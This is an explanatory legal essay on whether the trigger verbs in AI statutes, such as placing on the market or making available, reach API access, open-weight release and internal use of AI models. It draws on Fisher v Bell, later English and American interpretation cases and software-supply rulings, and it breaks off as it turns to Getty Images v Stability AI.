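# Do the verbs of AI law, such as "placing on the market", cover open-weight release and API access?

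## What did Fisher v Bell decide, and how does an AI model reach its users?

Under many AI laws, a company has a duty, or commits an offence, once it places an AI model on the market, makes it available, puts it into service, deploys it or exports it. The operative verb is the word for the act that triggers the duty.

Several of these verbs come from the regulation of physical goods, which a seller hands over and a buyer takes away. An AI company, by contrast, can let millions of people use a model without giving any of them a copy, publish the model for anyone to download, or keep it for its own staff. In each case, a regulator or court may have to decide whether the statute's verb covers what the company did.

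*Fisher v Bell*, which the Divisional Court decided on 10 November 1960, is the standard English example of a prosecution failing on that question. Students usually meet it in contract law, but it was a criminal case in which the court had to interpret a statute.

### The knife in the Bristol shop window

In 1959 Parliament set out to get rid of flick knives. The peer who moved the Bill in the House of Lords, in Hansard's *HL Deb 30 April 1959 vol 215 cc1194-206* (1959), described its aim as a ban on making, disposing of and importing them. Section 1(1) of the *Restriction of Offensive Weapons Act 1959* turned that aim into a list. A person committed an offence who did any of these things with a flick knife:

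- manufactured it
- sold it or hired it out
- offered it for sale or hire
- lent or gave it to any other person

A first offence carried up to three months in prison, a fine of up to £50, or both. A separate subsection banned imports.

Bell's Music Shop was in a Victorian arcade in Broadmead, Bristol. *Fisher v Bell Revisited* (Munday, 2013) recounts how a police officer saw a flick knife in the window with a label reading "Ejector knife—4s" (four shillings). The officer took the knife to show a superintendent, and Mr Bell mentioned that other policemen had already come in to ask about the knives. Bell replied "Fair enough" when the officer returned to announce a prosecution.

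The charge was offering the knife for sale. The local justices dismissed it because they did not consider a window display an offer, and the prosecution appealed. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, heard the appeal with two other judges. Hansard's *HC Deb 06 December 1960 vol 631 cc1074-6* (1960) records Barnett Janner, the MP behind the 1959 Act, reading the *Times* report of the judgment to the Commons. Lord Parker admitted that on first reading the papers he had been inclined to think it "just nonsense" to say that a priced knife in a window was not on offer, but he reluctantly dismissed the appeal.

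### Two steps, and a test

His reasoning had two steps, and they are worth pulling apart.

The first was about what "offers for sale" meant. The Act did not define the phrase, so Lord Parker assumed that Parliament knew its meaning in the general law. In contract law, an offer is a proposal that the other side can turn into a binding contract by accepting it. A shopkeeper who puts a price ticket in a window remains free to refuse the customer. Lawyers call the display an invitation to treat, meaning that the shopkeeper is inviting customers to make offers. The Court of Appeal had taken the same view of the shelves in a self-service chemist's in 1953. Lord Parker therefore concluded in *Fisher v Bell* that the display was "in no sense an offer for sale".

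The court still had to decide whether the Act covered the display anyway. Parliament's aim was well known, and Bell had plainly been trying to sell the knife. Purposive interpretation, which reads a provision in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve, would very probably have led to his conviction. Lord Parker looked instead at how Parliament wrote other statutes. Where it wanted to cover shop displays, it commonly wrote "exposing for sale" alongside "offering". Munday's examples include statutes about hares, animal protection and copyright. In several Acts, two of which counsel cited to the court, Parliament had instead defined "offer for sale" to include priced goods on display. The 1959 Act contained neither the phrase "exposing for sale" nor a definition of that kind.

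Two earlier cases seemed to support the opposite result. In *Keating v Horwood* (1926), a baker's van on its rounds carried underweight bread that customers could buy on the spot. In *Wiles v Maddison* (1943), Viscount Caldecote had remarked that a trader might be convicted of offering an article at too high a price by putting it in the shop window. Lord Parker distinguished both because the legislation in those cases also covered exposing goods for sale. He would not add that wording to the 1959 Act, and the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's headnote to *Fisher v Bell* summarises the point as "No power in court to fill in gaps."

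Exclusive construction means reading a list of acts as complete, so that an act not on it falls outside the statute. It is easy to confuse with the first step, partly because Lord Parker's comparison with other statutes supported both. Parliament's use of "offer or expose" elsewhere suggests that offering does not include exposing, and also that leaving out "expose" has consequences a court should respect.

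But either step could have gone differently without the other. If the 1959 Act had contained one of those stretched definitions, Bell would have been guilty of offering, and nobody would have needed to ask whether the list was complete. Bell would probably also have lost if the list had ended with a catch-all such as "or otherwise deals in", even though the display would still not have been an offer.

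This gives a test with two parts. Conduct escapes a statute of this kind only if:

1. no verb on the list, read with whatever definition the statute supplies, covers the conduct; and
2. the list is closed.

Anyone who argues that a statute doesn't cover an AI company's conduct has to establish both points. The first can take a lot of work, because it means going through every verb, and a modern statute may define its verbs at length, as the European Union's AI Act does.

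### The repair of 1961

Janner asked the Commons for leave to bring in an amending Bill on 6 December 1960, less than four weeks after the judgment. He thought "two or three words" would be enough. The *Restriction of Offensive Weapons Act 1961*, passed on 18 May 1961, added fourteen words after "offers for sale or hire": "or exposes or has in his possession for the purpose of sale or hire". The amendment came into force a month later. Until then, a shopkeeper could keep a priced flick knife in the window without committing the offence that the police had accused Bell of.

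"Exposes" alone would have reversed the result in the case. The words about possession went further. Eric Fletcher, who seconded the motion for the Bill's third reading, explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 April 1961 vol 638 cc1617-20* (1961) that they would catch the shopkeeper who had knives to sell but kept them out of view. The 1961 Act also extended the 1959 Act's import ban to Northern Ireland. The 1959 Act had not applied there, so people were bringing knives into Northern Ireland and then moving them on to Great Britain.

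Janner's drafting slip was a common one. He told the House that the Weights and Measures Bill, then before the Lords, had the same flaw and needed about seven amendments. About a month earlier, a shopkeeper had escaped conviction over obscene photographs on the same argument. Yet Janner thought that, even with a verb missing, the 1959 Act had almost entirely removed the danger from flick knives, and he reckoned that a case like Bell's might come up once in a thousand.

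The added words are still in the revised text of the *Restriction of Offensive Weapons Act 1959*. The list in Ireland's 1990 offensive weapons legislation, as published in the Irish Statute Book, included "exposes" and "puts on display". English courts applied *Fisher v Bell* to other statutes in 1968 and 1972.

### Who holds the model?

A flick knife is in one place at a time, and selling it means parting with it. The core of an AI model, by contrast, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces through long and expensive training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto a suitable computer and enters a question or an image, and the computer calculates the output. Anyone who holds the weights can do this whenever they like and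 can also alter the model by training it further, while everyone else depends on a holder to run it for them.

The weights are also files, so a developer can give away a copy and keep the original. Under a statute about selling, supplying or making available, it therefore matters who ends up holding the weights and what, if anything, changes hands in each way a model reaches people.

| Route | Who holds the weights | What changes hands |
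|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or app | The developer or its cloud host | Outputs, which go to the user |
| API access | The developer or its cloud host | Outputs, which go to the customer's software |
| Copy on a customer's servers | The customer, as well as the developer | A copy of the weights, for that customer |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | A copy of the weights, for anyone who wants one |
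| Internal use | The developer | Nothing leaves the organisation |

Researchers tend to arrange such routes on a scale from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Two changes along this scale matter when reading a statute. Outsiders first gain use of the model, and further along they gain the model itself. Whether a statutory verb covers a release may depend on where the release falls relative to each change.

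When someone uses a chatbot, they type into a web page or phone app, which sends the text to a data centre. The model runs there, and the answer is sent back. The phone app normally just connects to the service and doesn't contain the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the image generator Midjourney as an example of this kind of access and compares it to consumer software in the cloud.

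An API, or application programming interface, does the same job for programs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a set of rules and protocols that lets software applications communicate (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A business writes its own product, which sends requests to the developer's servers and uses the outputs it gets back, and the business's customers may not know whose model they are using.

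Because the developer keeps the weights, it retains some control over the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer can update the safety filters, monitor how people use the service, cut off a customer or shut the service down. API access can also let customers do more than query the model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that OpenAI was already letting customers fine-tune the model behind ChatGPT on their own data through an API, so they could adapt the model without ever holding it.

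Sometimes a cloud host, rather than the developer, runs the servers. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, sells access to models from several companies. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs each company's models in dedicated accounts that the company cannot enter. An answer on Amazon's help forum, AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes documentation saying that each developer uploads its models to an escrow account. The end customer receives only outputs, as with any other API. But a complete copy of the weights has gone onto another company's machines, and a statute about supplying a model might cover that transfer even if it did not cover the customer's access.

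**Copies for particular customers.** A developer can also install the model on a customer's own servers, which may appeal to a customer that does not want its data to leave its premises. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 for providers of general-purpose AI models include both a physical copy and a copy on the customer's own infrastructure among their examples of supply routes. Of all the routes, this is the closest to an ordinary delivery of goods, because an identifiable recipient has the copy afterwards.

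In an **open-weight release**, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download them, usually by uploading the files to a repository such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. The developer may do nothing more after the upload. Strangers download the files themselves, so this route is the most like Bell's shop window, except that they can take what is on display without asking.

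Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Özcan and colleagues explain that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Licence terms may also apply, but they are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. The developer also cannot recall the weights, because anyone who has them can keep copying and sharing them.

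This route matters mainly because capable models are released through it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

A company can offer the same model by more than one route at once. Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion both through a web application called DreamStudio and as a direct download. If a law's verb covered only one of those routes, the law would not apply to the company when it offered the same model by the other.

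**Internal use.** At the closed end, the developer keeps the model for itself. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives Google's Flamingo as an example of a model that outside users could not interact with at all, and compares this to the trading algorithms that hedge funds run privately. The boundary of the category is unclear. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* includes a case where Google builds its own language model into Google Search. The weights never leave Google and no outsider has direct access to the model, but the public uses a search engine that depends on it.

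## When do courts treat a list of acts as closed?

Lord Parker read the 1959 Act's list as complete, so Bell was not convicted. An English court might decide the case differently today, because English judges have moved towards purposive interpretation since 1960. American judges have moved away from it over the same period. Judges in both countries tend to be more careful with criminal statutes than with others.

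### The argument for stopping at the words

The argument for treating a list of acts as closed is that people should be able to tell from a statute what it forbids. Suppose a trader reads the statute and sees that a practice is not on the list of forbidden acts. If a court later adds it, the trader has broken a rule that nobody had written down. Lord Nicholls thought that citizens "should be able to rely upon what they read in an Act of Parliament", as the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales quotes in *The Significance of Purpose in Purposive Construction of Legislation* (2025). Criminal law applies the same idea more strictly through the legality principle, under which a state may not punish anyone for conduct that the law did not make punishable in foreseeable terms. This is the reason for the rule, stated by Blackstone in the eighteenth century, that courts must construe penal statutes strictly.

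Another reason for courts not to extend a list is that writing it is the legislature's job. Members of Parliament vote on a text, which may be a compromise that stops where it does because a longer list would not have passed. Purpose is also an unreliable guide. Sales cites the American scholar William Eskridge's complaint that purpose is "too easy to determine", because a court can usually find several and state each as broadly as it likes. In *Fisher v Bell*, for example, Bell's window display plainly worked against the 1959 Act's purpose if that purpose was to get rid of flick knives. But the peer who moved the Bill described a ban on making, disposing of and importing the knives, and Bell had not yet disposed of any.

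Leaving out a familiar verb is also some evidence that Parliament meant the list to cover less, as Lord Parker's comparison with other statutes suggested. Parliament can add a verb it forgot, as it did after *Fisher v Bell*, but a court that wrongly adds one convicts someone for an act Parliament did not prohibit.

### The argument for going further

Nobody can draft a complete list. In 1969 the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, complained that literal reading assumed an "unattainable perfection in draftsmanship". One of their examples, which Sales retells, was a workman who fell while mending the neon lights on a cinema. His employer had provided inadequate safety guards but was liable only if the workman had been repairing "a building". In 1967 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that he had been repairing something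 *on* a building, so he lost.

Literal reading can also make statutes worse. As Lord Bingham pointed out in 2003, drafters will try to provide for every contingency if judges refuse to fill in omissions. Omissions are harder to spot in the longer lists that result.

The fair-warning argument is weaker than it looks in Bell's own case. Most people would say that a priced knife in a shop window is on offer, as Lord Parker himself first thought. If the law surprised Bell, it was probably because of the technical meaning of "offer" that cleared him. Exclusive construction protects people who never read the statute, and whose lawyers found the gap afterwards, as much as people who relied on its words.

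### Expressio unius

Lawyers who argue that a list is closed often cite the Latin maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that naming one thing excludes others. If a park's rules allow dogs and horses, a visitor may infer that goats are not allowed.

The inference works only if the drafter considered goats and left them out on purpose, rather than forgetting them. Lord Justice Lopes warned in *Colquhoun v Brooks* (1888) that the maxim was often a valuable servant but a dangerous master, because omissions are often accidents. The US Supreme Court similarly limited the maxim in *Barnhart v Peabody Coal* (2003) to lists whose items belong together so closely that an omission looks deliberate.

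The presumption that a specific provision displaces a general one is closely related to the maxim. The High Court rejected an argument based on it in *London Borough of Merton, R (on the application of) v Sinclair Collis* (2010). Children working for the council had bought cigarettes from vending machines in eight pubs. One subsection of the Children and Young Persons Act 1933 made it an offence to sell tobacco to anyone under 18. Another let magistrates order precautions for a machine that under-18s had used, or order its removal. The company that ran the machines argued that Parliament had dealt with vending machines only in the second subsection, and a district judge had agreed.

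Mr Justice Mitting saw nothing illogical in Parliament creating a criminal offence and, separately, a way to bring the machines under control. He also held that filling a machine with cigarettes and inviting people to put money in was a classic way of selling goods. He took his definition of a sale from the Sale of Goods Act. That technical meaning helped the prosecution, whereas Bell had been acquitted because of a technical meaning.

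The maxim adds little when the list is of criminal acts. Conduct is lawful unless some law forbids it, so an act that no listed verb covers is not an offence even without the maxim. The two sides are really arguing about whether the court may widen one of the verbs or add another.

### Birds and used cars

At first the English courts followed Lord Parker, who also sat in *Partridge v Crittenden* (1968). According to the High Court's later summary in *Wm Morrisons Supermarkets Plc v Reading Borough Council* (2012), Partridge had advertised cage and aviary birds, and a reader sent a cheque for a bramblefinch hen and received one. Partridge was charged with offering the bird for sale, but the 1968 court held that his advertisement, like Bell's window, only invited offers.

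A critic of *Fisher v Bell* had suggested in the *Criminal Law Review* that "offer for sale" might mean something different in criminal law than in contract law. Lord Parker rejected the idea as a "naked usurpation of the legislative function", a phrase Lord Simonds had used in a 1952 case.

The bird-protection statute in *Partridge* also covered selling and possessing for sale, and Partridge had done both. Mr Justice Ashworth remarked that, of three possible offences, the prosecution had chosen the one that could not succeed. A prosecutor can therefore lose by charging under the wrong verb, even when another verb in the statute covers what the defendant did.

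In *British Car Auctions v Wright* (1972), an auctioneer was accused of offering to sell an unroadworthy car. The court held that the auctioneer had not offered to sell it, because at an auction the bidders make the offers and the auctioneer accepts one. Oldridge's *Selling of defective vehicles* explains that the Road Traffic Act 1972 made it an offence to sell or supply such a vehicle, or to offer to do either. The Road Traffic Act 1988 also made it an offence to expose one for sale.

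The same distinction helped Derek Wilde stay out of prison in *Norgren v Technomarketing*, which *Commercial Motor* (1984) reported to vehicle buyers as a warning about the limits of their legal protection. But the line of cases seems to have ended. ICLR's index lists judgments that cite *Fisher v Bell* as late as 2021, but none after 1972 that applied it.

### Ten cigarettes in Reading

The *Morrisons* case is the best evidence that English courts have changed their approach. In September 2009 a 15-year-old bought ten cigarettes at a Morrisons supermarket in Reading and handed them to a council officer outside. Magistrates convicted the company of selling tobacco to a person under 18 and fined it £2,000.

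On appeal, Morrisons relied, as Bell had, on the contract-law meaning of a word. It argued that a sale transfers ownership to the buyer, and that the cigarettes became the council's property because the boy was buying as the council's agent. Morrisons had therefore, it said, sold them to the council and not to anyone under 18. The company cited *Fisher v Bell* and *Partridge* for the proposition that a word keeps its contract-law meaning unless something else in the statute shows otherwise.

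Mr Justice Lloyd Jones accepted that the boy was probably an agent. He also accepted that criminal liability could turn on a fine point of civil law, though he thought this might be undesirable. He dismissed the appeal for three reasons:

- The offence applied to sales to a young person "whether for his own use or not", and a young person buying for someone else will often be that person's agent.
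- The Act made an exception for uniformed messenger boys, who would also normally be buying for somebody else, and the exception would be pointless if sales to agents fell outside the offence anyway.
- The mischief, meaning the problem that Parliament wanted to deal with, was shops failing to judge the age of the customer at the counter. Who ended up owning the cigarettes had nothing to do with that.

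Lord Justice Hooper added that, if the company's argument were right, a shop could avoid the Act by putting up a sign telling under-18s that they would not own what they bought. He also doubted whether a court would now read "offer for sale" as Lord Parker had, given "the modern practice" of looking at the mischief a statute was meant to address.

That doubt was a passing remark and doesn't overrule anything. The court also had two clues in the Act's wording, while the prosecution of Bell had nothing comparable. Munday, whose 2013 article on *Fisher v Bell* also examines *Morrisons*, notes that the judges did not mention how serious a conviction could be. A shop that commits three tobacco offences within two years can lose the right to sell tobacco for up to a year. He also thinks the company would have had a better argument if the boy had told the sales assistant that he was buying for the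 council.

### Correcting a drafter's mistake

Courts sometimes go beyond reading a verb broadly and add words to the statute. The House of Lords set out when they may do so in *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000). The case concerned a consequential change that the Arbitration Act 1996 had made to another statute. Read literally, the change abolished the right to appeal a court's decision on whether to halt a lawsuit so that the parties could go to arbitration.

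Lord Nicholls was sure that nobody had intended this. He relied partly on an inference in the style of expressio unius. The drafter had expressly restricted appeals in section after section, so where a section didn't mention appeals, the drafter must have meant not to restrict them. Here the inference was persuasive because the drafter had followed a visible pattern, and Lord Nicholls used it to reject a literal reading.

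He held that a court may correct a statute in this way only if it is "abundantly sure" of three things:

1. what the provision was intended to achieve;
2. that the drafter and Parliament failed, by inadvertence, to achieve it; and
3. the substance of what Parliament would have enacted if it had noticed the mistake, though not necessarily the exact words.

Lord Nicholls thought the third condition was crucial because without it the court would be making law. Even when all three conditions hold, a court may have to leave the mistake uncorrected because the correction is too big or too far from the language of the Act, or because the subject calls for strict interpretation, "as in penal legislation".

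Bell's prosecutors could not rely on *Inco*, which was decided forty years later, but Munday thinks that it would almost certainly not have helped them. Statutes and earlier cases had given "offer for sale" an established technical meaning, and a court must assume that Parliament knew it. A court would therefore find it hard to be abundantly sure that the omission was a mistake, even though a minister shown the problem in 1959 might have seen at once that the drafting was defective.

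The third condition would also have caused some difficulty. When Parliament amended the Act in 1961, it added both exposing for sale and possession for the purpose of sale, and a court in 1960 could not have known that Parliament would go so far. A prosecutor could fairly reply that any sensible amendment would have covered a priced knife in a window. But the Act was penal, so Lord Nicholls's caution would still have applied.

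Munday is less convinced by another defence of Lord Parker's reading, that the Act was written for a particular trade in that trade's language, because the Act's list also covered people who made, hired out or lent flick knives. He accepts that courts now seem more willing to correct Parliament's oversights than they used to be.

### New techniques and old words

In other cases the drafting was adequate when Parliament passed the Act, but a later invention made its application uncertain. The Abortion Act 1967 made an abortion lawful, under certain conditions, if a pregnancy was "terminated by a registered medical practitioner". Hospitals later adopted a method of medical induction in which nurses carried out part of the procedure on a doctor's instructions. In *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom* (1981), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the doctor was still the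 one terminating the pregnancy.

Lord Wilberforce was in the minority, but later courts adopted his test for new developments. A court starts with the circumstances Parliament knew about when it passed the Act. It may apply the Act to something new if that thing is of the same kind as what Parliament was dealing with, or if the Act has a clear purpose that can be fulfilled only by extending it. The court should be less willing to do this if Parliament meant the Act to be narrow, and much less willing if the new thing differs in kind or scale. It must never ask what Parliament would have done about the new thing and then supply the answer itself.

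That last prohibition is in tension with *Inco*, whose third condition requires a court to answer almost exactly that question. But Lord Nicholls was dealing with a drafting error, where Parliament had already decided what it wanted, while Lord Wilberforce was dealing with something Parliament had never considered. A lawyer who wants a court to fill a gap therefore has to say which kind of gap it is.

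The House of Lords adopted Lord Wilberforce's test in a case about cloning. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cell nuclear replacement, which produced Dolly the sheep, involves no fertilisation, as Howells explains in *Quintavalle and the purposive approach* (2010). Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance argued that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act, which would have left them unregulated. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle)* (2001), Mr Justice Crane agreed. Eleven days later, the Lords were debating a Human Reproductive Cloning Bill, as Hansard (2001) records.

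The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos outside the body, however they were created. The words about fertilisation fixed when protection began and did not limit which embryos the Act protected. The Act contained criminal offences, but nobody in the case faced prosecution.

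Lord Bingham relied on Parliament not knowing in 1990 that an embryo could exist without fertilisation. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* calls this "complete rubbish" because the Warnock Report of 1984, which led to the Act, had discussed creating embryos by nuclear replacement. But the same organisation's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* treats the technique as one that people had not thought possible in 1990.

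Whether Parliament knew about cloning matters because courts applying Lord Wilberforce's test are most willing to extend a statute when Parliament could not have foreseen the new development. If Parliament knew about cloning and still wrote "fertilisation", the omission looks much more like a choice. Legislators writing about AI in the 2020s almost certainly know that companies sell API access and publish weights.

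English courts now presume that a statute is "always speaking", so they normally apply its words as people understand them today. Head of Legal's *Is a digital newspaper a newspaper* (2023) calls this the opposite of American originalism. The presumption can give way to other rules, and in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners* (2023) the UK Supreme Court had to weigh it against the rule that courts read tax exemptions strictly.

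Courts don't always read lists narrowly in criminal cases either. In *R v Z* (2005) the House of Lords held that a ban on the Irish Republican Army also covered the Real IRA, a breakaway group that the list of banned organisations didn't name.

### The American version

American courts have moved the other way. According to Sales, purposive interpretation dominated there for much of the twentieth century, until textualism began to displace it in the 1980s. Textualists hold that a court should follow the ordinary meaning of the enacted words and ignore outside evidence of what the legislature intended. Justice Antonin Scalia, the movement's best-known judge, objected that reading for purpose "frees the judge from interpretive scruples". Textualism is now the dominant approach on the US Supreme Court.

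A textualist might not have acquitted Bell. Ordinary people say that a priced knife in a window is on offer, so the case would depend on whether "offers for sale" was a legal term of art. If it was, a textualist would be especially unlikely to add "exposes" to the list.

Criminal defendants can also invoke the rule of lenity, the American name for strict construction, under which a court resolves real ambiguity in a penal statute in the defendant's favour. Munday observes that lawyers invoke the principle often and courts apply it unevenly. American courts usually turn to it only after the other tools of interpretation have failed.

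The American case closest to *Fisher v Bell* is *McBoyle v United States* (1931). A federal law of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. Its definition listed cars, trucks and motorcycles and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be taken from Illinois to Oklahoma. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Holmes wrote that people deserve fair warning in language that the common world will understand, and that "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land. He added that aeroplanes were well known in 1919 but Congress had not mentioned them. Courts may therefore read a catch-all at the end of a list more narrowly than its literal words suggest.

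### When a gap is likely

A defendant has the best chance of repeating Bell's success under a penal provision, because fair warning matters most there and Lord Nicholls would have hesitated to correct even an obvious mistake in one. But a penal provision is not enough by itself, as Morrisons' case shows.

The verb should also have a settled technical meaning that is narrower than its everyday one. "Offer" had such a meaning, which excluded Bell's display. "Sells" had one too, but it did not help the vending-machine company because the machine's transactions met the definition. When a word has no history in the general law, a defendant has a much weaker argument for a narrow reading, and a court is freer to read the word in light of the statute's purpose.

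The third thing to look for is a sister statute that uses the missing word, which makes the omission look deliberate. AI law is too young to have traditional set phrases like "offer or expose for sale". But once one AI statute expressly mentions remote access to a model, a company can cite it to argue that legislators deliberately left remote access out of another.

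## How have courts applied older verbs to software and online access?

Courts have had few chances to interpret the verbs in AI statutes, but they have spent decades deciding whether older verbs such as "supplies", "imports", "sells" and "performs" cover software that people download or use over a network. One of the most recent decisions is about the weights of an AI model.

### Shrimp machines and master disks

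In 1972, US patent law treated anyone who "makes, uses or sells" a patented invention within the United States as an infringer. Laitram held patents on shrimp-deveining machinery, so a competitor, Deepsouth, could not sell complete machines in the United States. Deepsouth instead shipped the parts to foreign buyers in three separate boxes, and the buyers could assemble a machine in less than an hour. In *Deepsouth v Laitram* (1972), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not infringement, because the patents covered a combination of parts and nobody had combined them in the United States.

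Congress responded twelve years later, in 1984, by adding section 271(f). Under that section, a company also infringes if it "supplies" the components of a patented invention from the United States in a way that actively induces someone to combine them abroad, a rule that works well for physical components such as machine parts.

The Supreme Court had to apply the verb "supply" to software in *Microsoft v AT&T* (2007). AT&T had a patent on a device for encoding and compressing recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed could do what the patent described. Microsoft sent each foreign manufacturer a master version of Windows, on a disk or as an encrypted transmission. The manufacturer made its own copies from the master and installed them on the computers it sold. AT&T wanted damages for the foreign computers too, and the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, agreed.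 It reasoned that, because software is so easy to copy, sending one master amounts to supplying every copy.

The Supreme Court reversed, seven to one. Justice Ginsburg compared software in the abstract to a blueprint, which tells someone how to build a thing but isn't a part of it. Only an actual copy of Windows could be a component. The copies inside the foreign computers were made abroad, so Microsoft had not supplied them from the United States, even though copying was easy. She accepted that this might leave a loophole for software makers, but thought Congress should decide whether to close it, as it had after *Deepsouth*. She also relied on a presumption that American patent law stops at the border. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the master disk was more like a warehouse full of components.

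Congress has not rewritten section 271(f) for software. On Ginsburg's reasoning, if an American AI company sends its weights to a foreign cloud host, which copies them onto thousands of machines, the company has supplied one copy and the host has made the rest. A statute that forbids supplying any copy would still cover the first transfer, but a duty or penalty based on the number of copies supplied would count only that one.

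### Teeth and newspapers

Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, act against the importation of "articles" that infringe a patent. ClearCorrect made transparent plastic aligners for straightening teeth. Its American business sent scans of patients' teeth to Pakistan, where staff created a series of digital models, each with the teeth moved a little further. Only data crossed the border, because the staff transmitted the models to Texas, where ClearCorrect 3D-printed them and shaped the aligners over them.

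In *ClearCorrect v International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit held by two votes to one that an article is a material thing, rejecting the Commission's decision that the data files were articles. Chief Judge Prost relied on dictionaries from around the time Congress wrote the statute, and on the statute's remedies, which include keeping goods out at the border and seizing them. Customs officers can't do either to a transmission. Judge Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the statute to cover new kinds of unfair import competition as they arose. Congress has not changed the word "articles" since the decision.

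The British newspaper case looks similar, although the judges had much less freedom. The UK has long charged value added tax (VAT) on "newspapers" at a zero rate. News Corp argued that this rate also covered digital editions of *The Times*, *The Sun* and their Sunday papers, read on tablets, e-readers, phones and websites. One tribunal rejected the argument and the next accepted it, but the Court of Appeal and then, in 2023, the UK Supreme Court ruled against the company.

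Largely because of European law, the strict reading of tax exemptions prevailed in News Corp's case over the "always speaking" presumption, which lets courts update old words. The UK could keep its existing zero rates but couldn't extend them, and the judges considered digital editions different in kind from the printed papers the rate was for. VAT law treats a printed paper as goods and a digital edition as a service.

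By then the government had already zero-rated electronic publications from 1 May 2020, so the Supreme Court was deciding only who should bear the tax for earlier years.

### When a download is a sale

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more generous with verbs taken from trade in goods.

Oracle let customers download its database software from its website and use it indefinitely for a single payment, under a non-transferable licence. UsedSoft bought licences that Oracle's customers no longer needed and resold them. Under the EU's Software Directive, the "first sale" of a copy of a program in the Union ends the copyright owner's control over further distribution of that copy. Oracle said it had sold nothing, because it had only granted licences.

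In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (C-128/11, 2012) the Court held that the download and the licence had to be considered together. The customer had paid a price reflecting the value of the copy and could keep using it forever, which amounted to a transfer of ownership and so to a sale. The label on the contract did not decide the matter, since a supplier could otherwise escape the rule by writing "licence" instead of "sale". It also made no difference that the customer had downloaded the program instead of receiving it on a disc.

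In *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (C-410/19, 2021), Computer Associates had appointed The Software Incubator as a sales agent for its software and later ended the arrangement. EU law entitles some commercial agents to compensation when this happens, but only if they negotiate "the sale or the purchase of goods". The customers had received the software electronically, and the English Court of Appeal thought that something intangible couldn't be goods. The Court of Justice held that it could, and that there was a sale of goods where the customer paid a fee and received a perpetual licence.

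Neither ruling would make API access a sale, because an API customer never gets a copy and can use the model only while the service lasts. The rulings don't obviously cover open-weight release either. The downloader gets a lasting copy but usually pays nothing for it, and payment was part of the Court's reasoning in both cases.

The Court did not adopt a general rule that downloads are sales. In *Tom Kabinet* (C-263/18, 2019), it considered second-hand e-books under a different copyright directive. That directive had one right for distributing copies and another for communicating a work to the public, which expressly included making it available for people to access when and where they chose. The Court held that e-book downloads fell under the second right. A court has less reason to extend a verb written for physical copies when the statute also has one written for online access.

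### The antenna in the warehouse

Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee. It kept thousands of antennas in a central building. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo's system assigned that person an antenna, made a personal copy of the broadcast and streamed it a few seconds behind the live signal. No two subscribers shared an antenna or a copy. Aereo therefore argued that it was renting out equipment, and that its subscribers were the ones using it.

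American copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right "to perform" it publicly. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that early cable companies, which picked up broadcasts with an antenna and sent them to homes by wire, did not perform the programmes. Congress overturned those rulings in 1976 by redefining performance and adding that performing publicly includes transmitting a performance to the public "by means of any device or process", even if people receive it in different places and at different times.

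In *ABC v Aereo* (2014) the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Aereo did perform. Justice Breyer reasoned that Congress had rewritten the law to cover cable companies, and that Aereo was very like one. He considered the individual antennas a technical difference that neither the broadcasters nor the viewers would notice. He said the decision did not settle how the law applied to cloud computing. Aereo suspended its service within days and filed for bankruptcy that November.

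Justice Scalia agreed that Aereo's service probably ought not to be allowed, but he dissented. In his view, a company performs a work only if it chooses the work itself, as a video-on-demand service does when it assembles a catalogue. Aereo's equipment responded automatically to the subscriber's choice, so he considered the company more like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He called the majority's approach "guilt by resemblance". He wrote that "[i]t is not the role of this Court to identify and plug loopholes", and that if Aereo had found one, Congress should deal with it.

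A company that runs a model on its servers could make Scalia's argument about many verbs. It would say that the user generates the output, because the user writes the prompt and the computer responds automatically. Breyer would respond by asking what the legislature was trying to regulate and whether the company's service is the same thing in substance.

### Stable Diffusion in the High Court

Getty Images, the photograph agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by training the model on millions of Getty's pictures, but dropped this claim shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, given by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith on 4 November 2025, is therefore about what happened after training, when the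 finished weights reached people in Britain.

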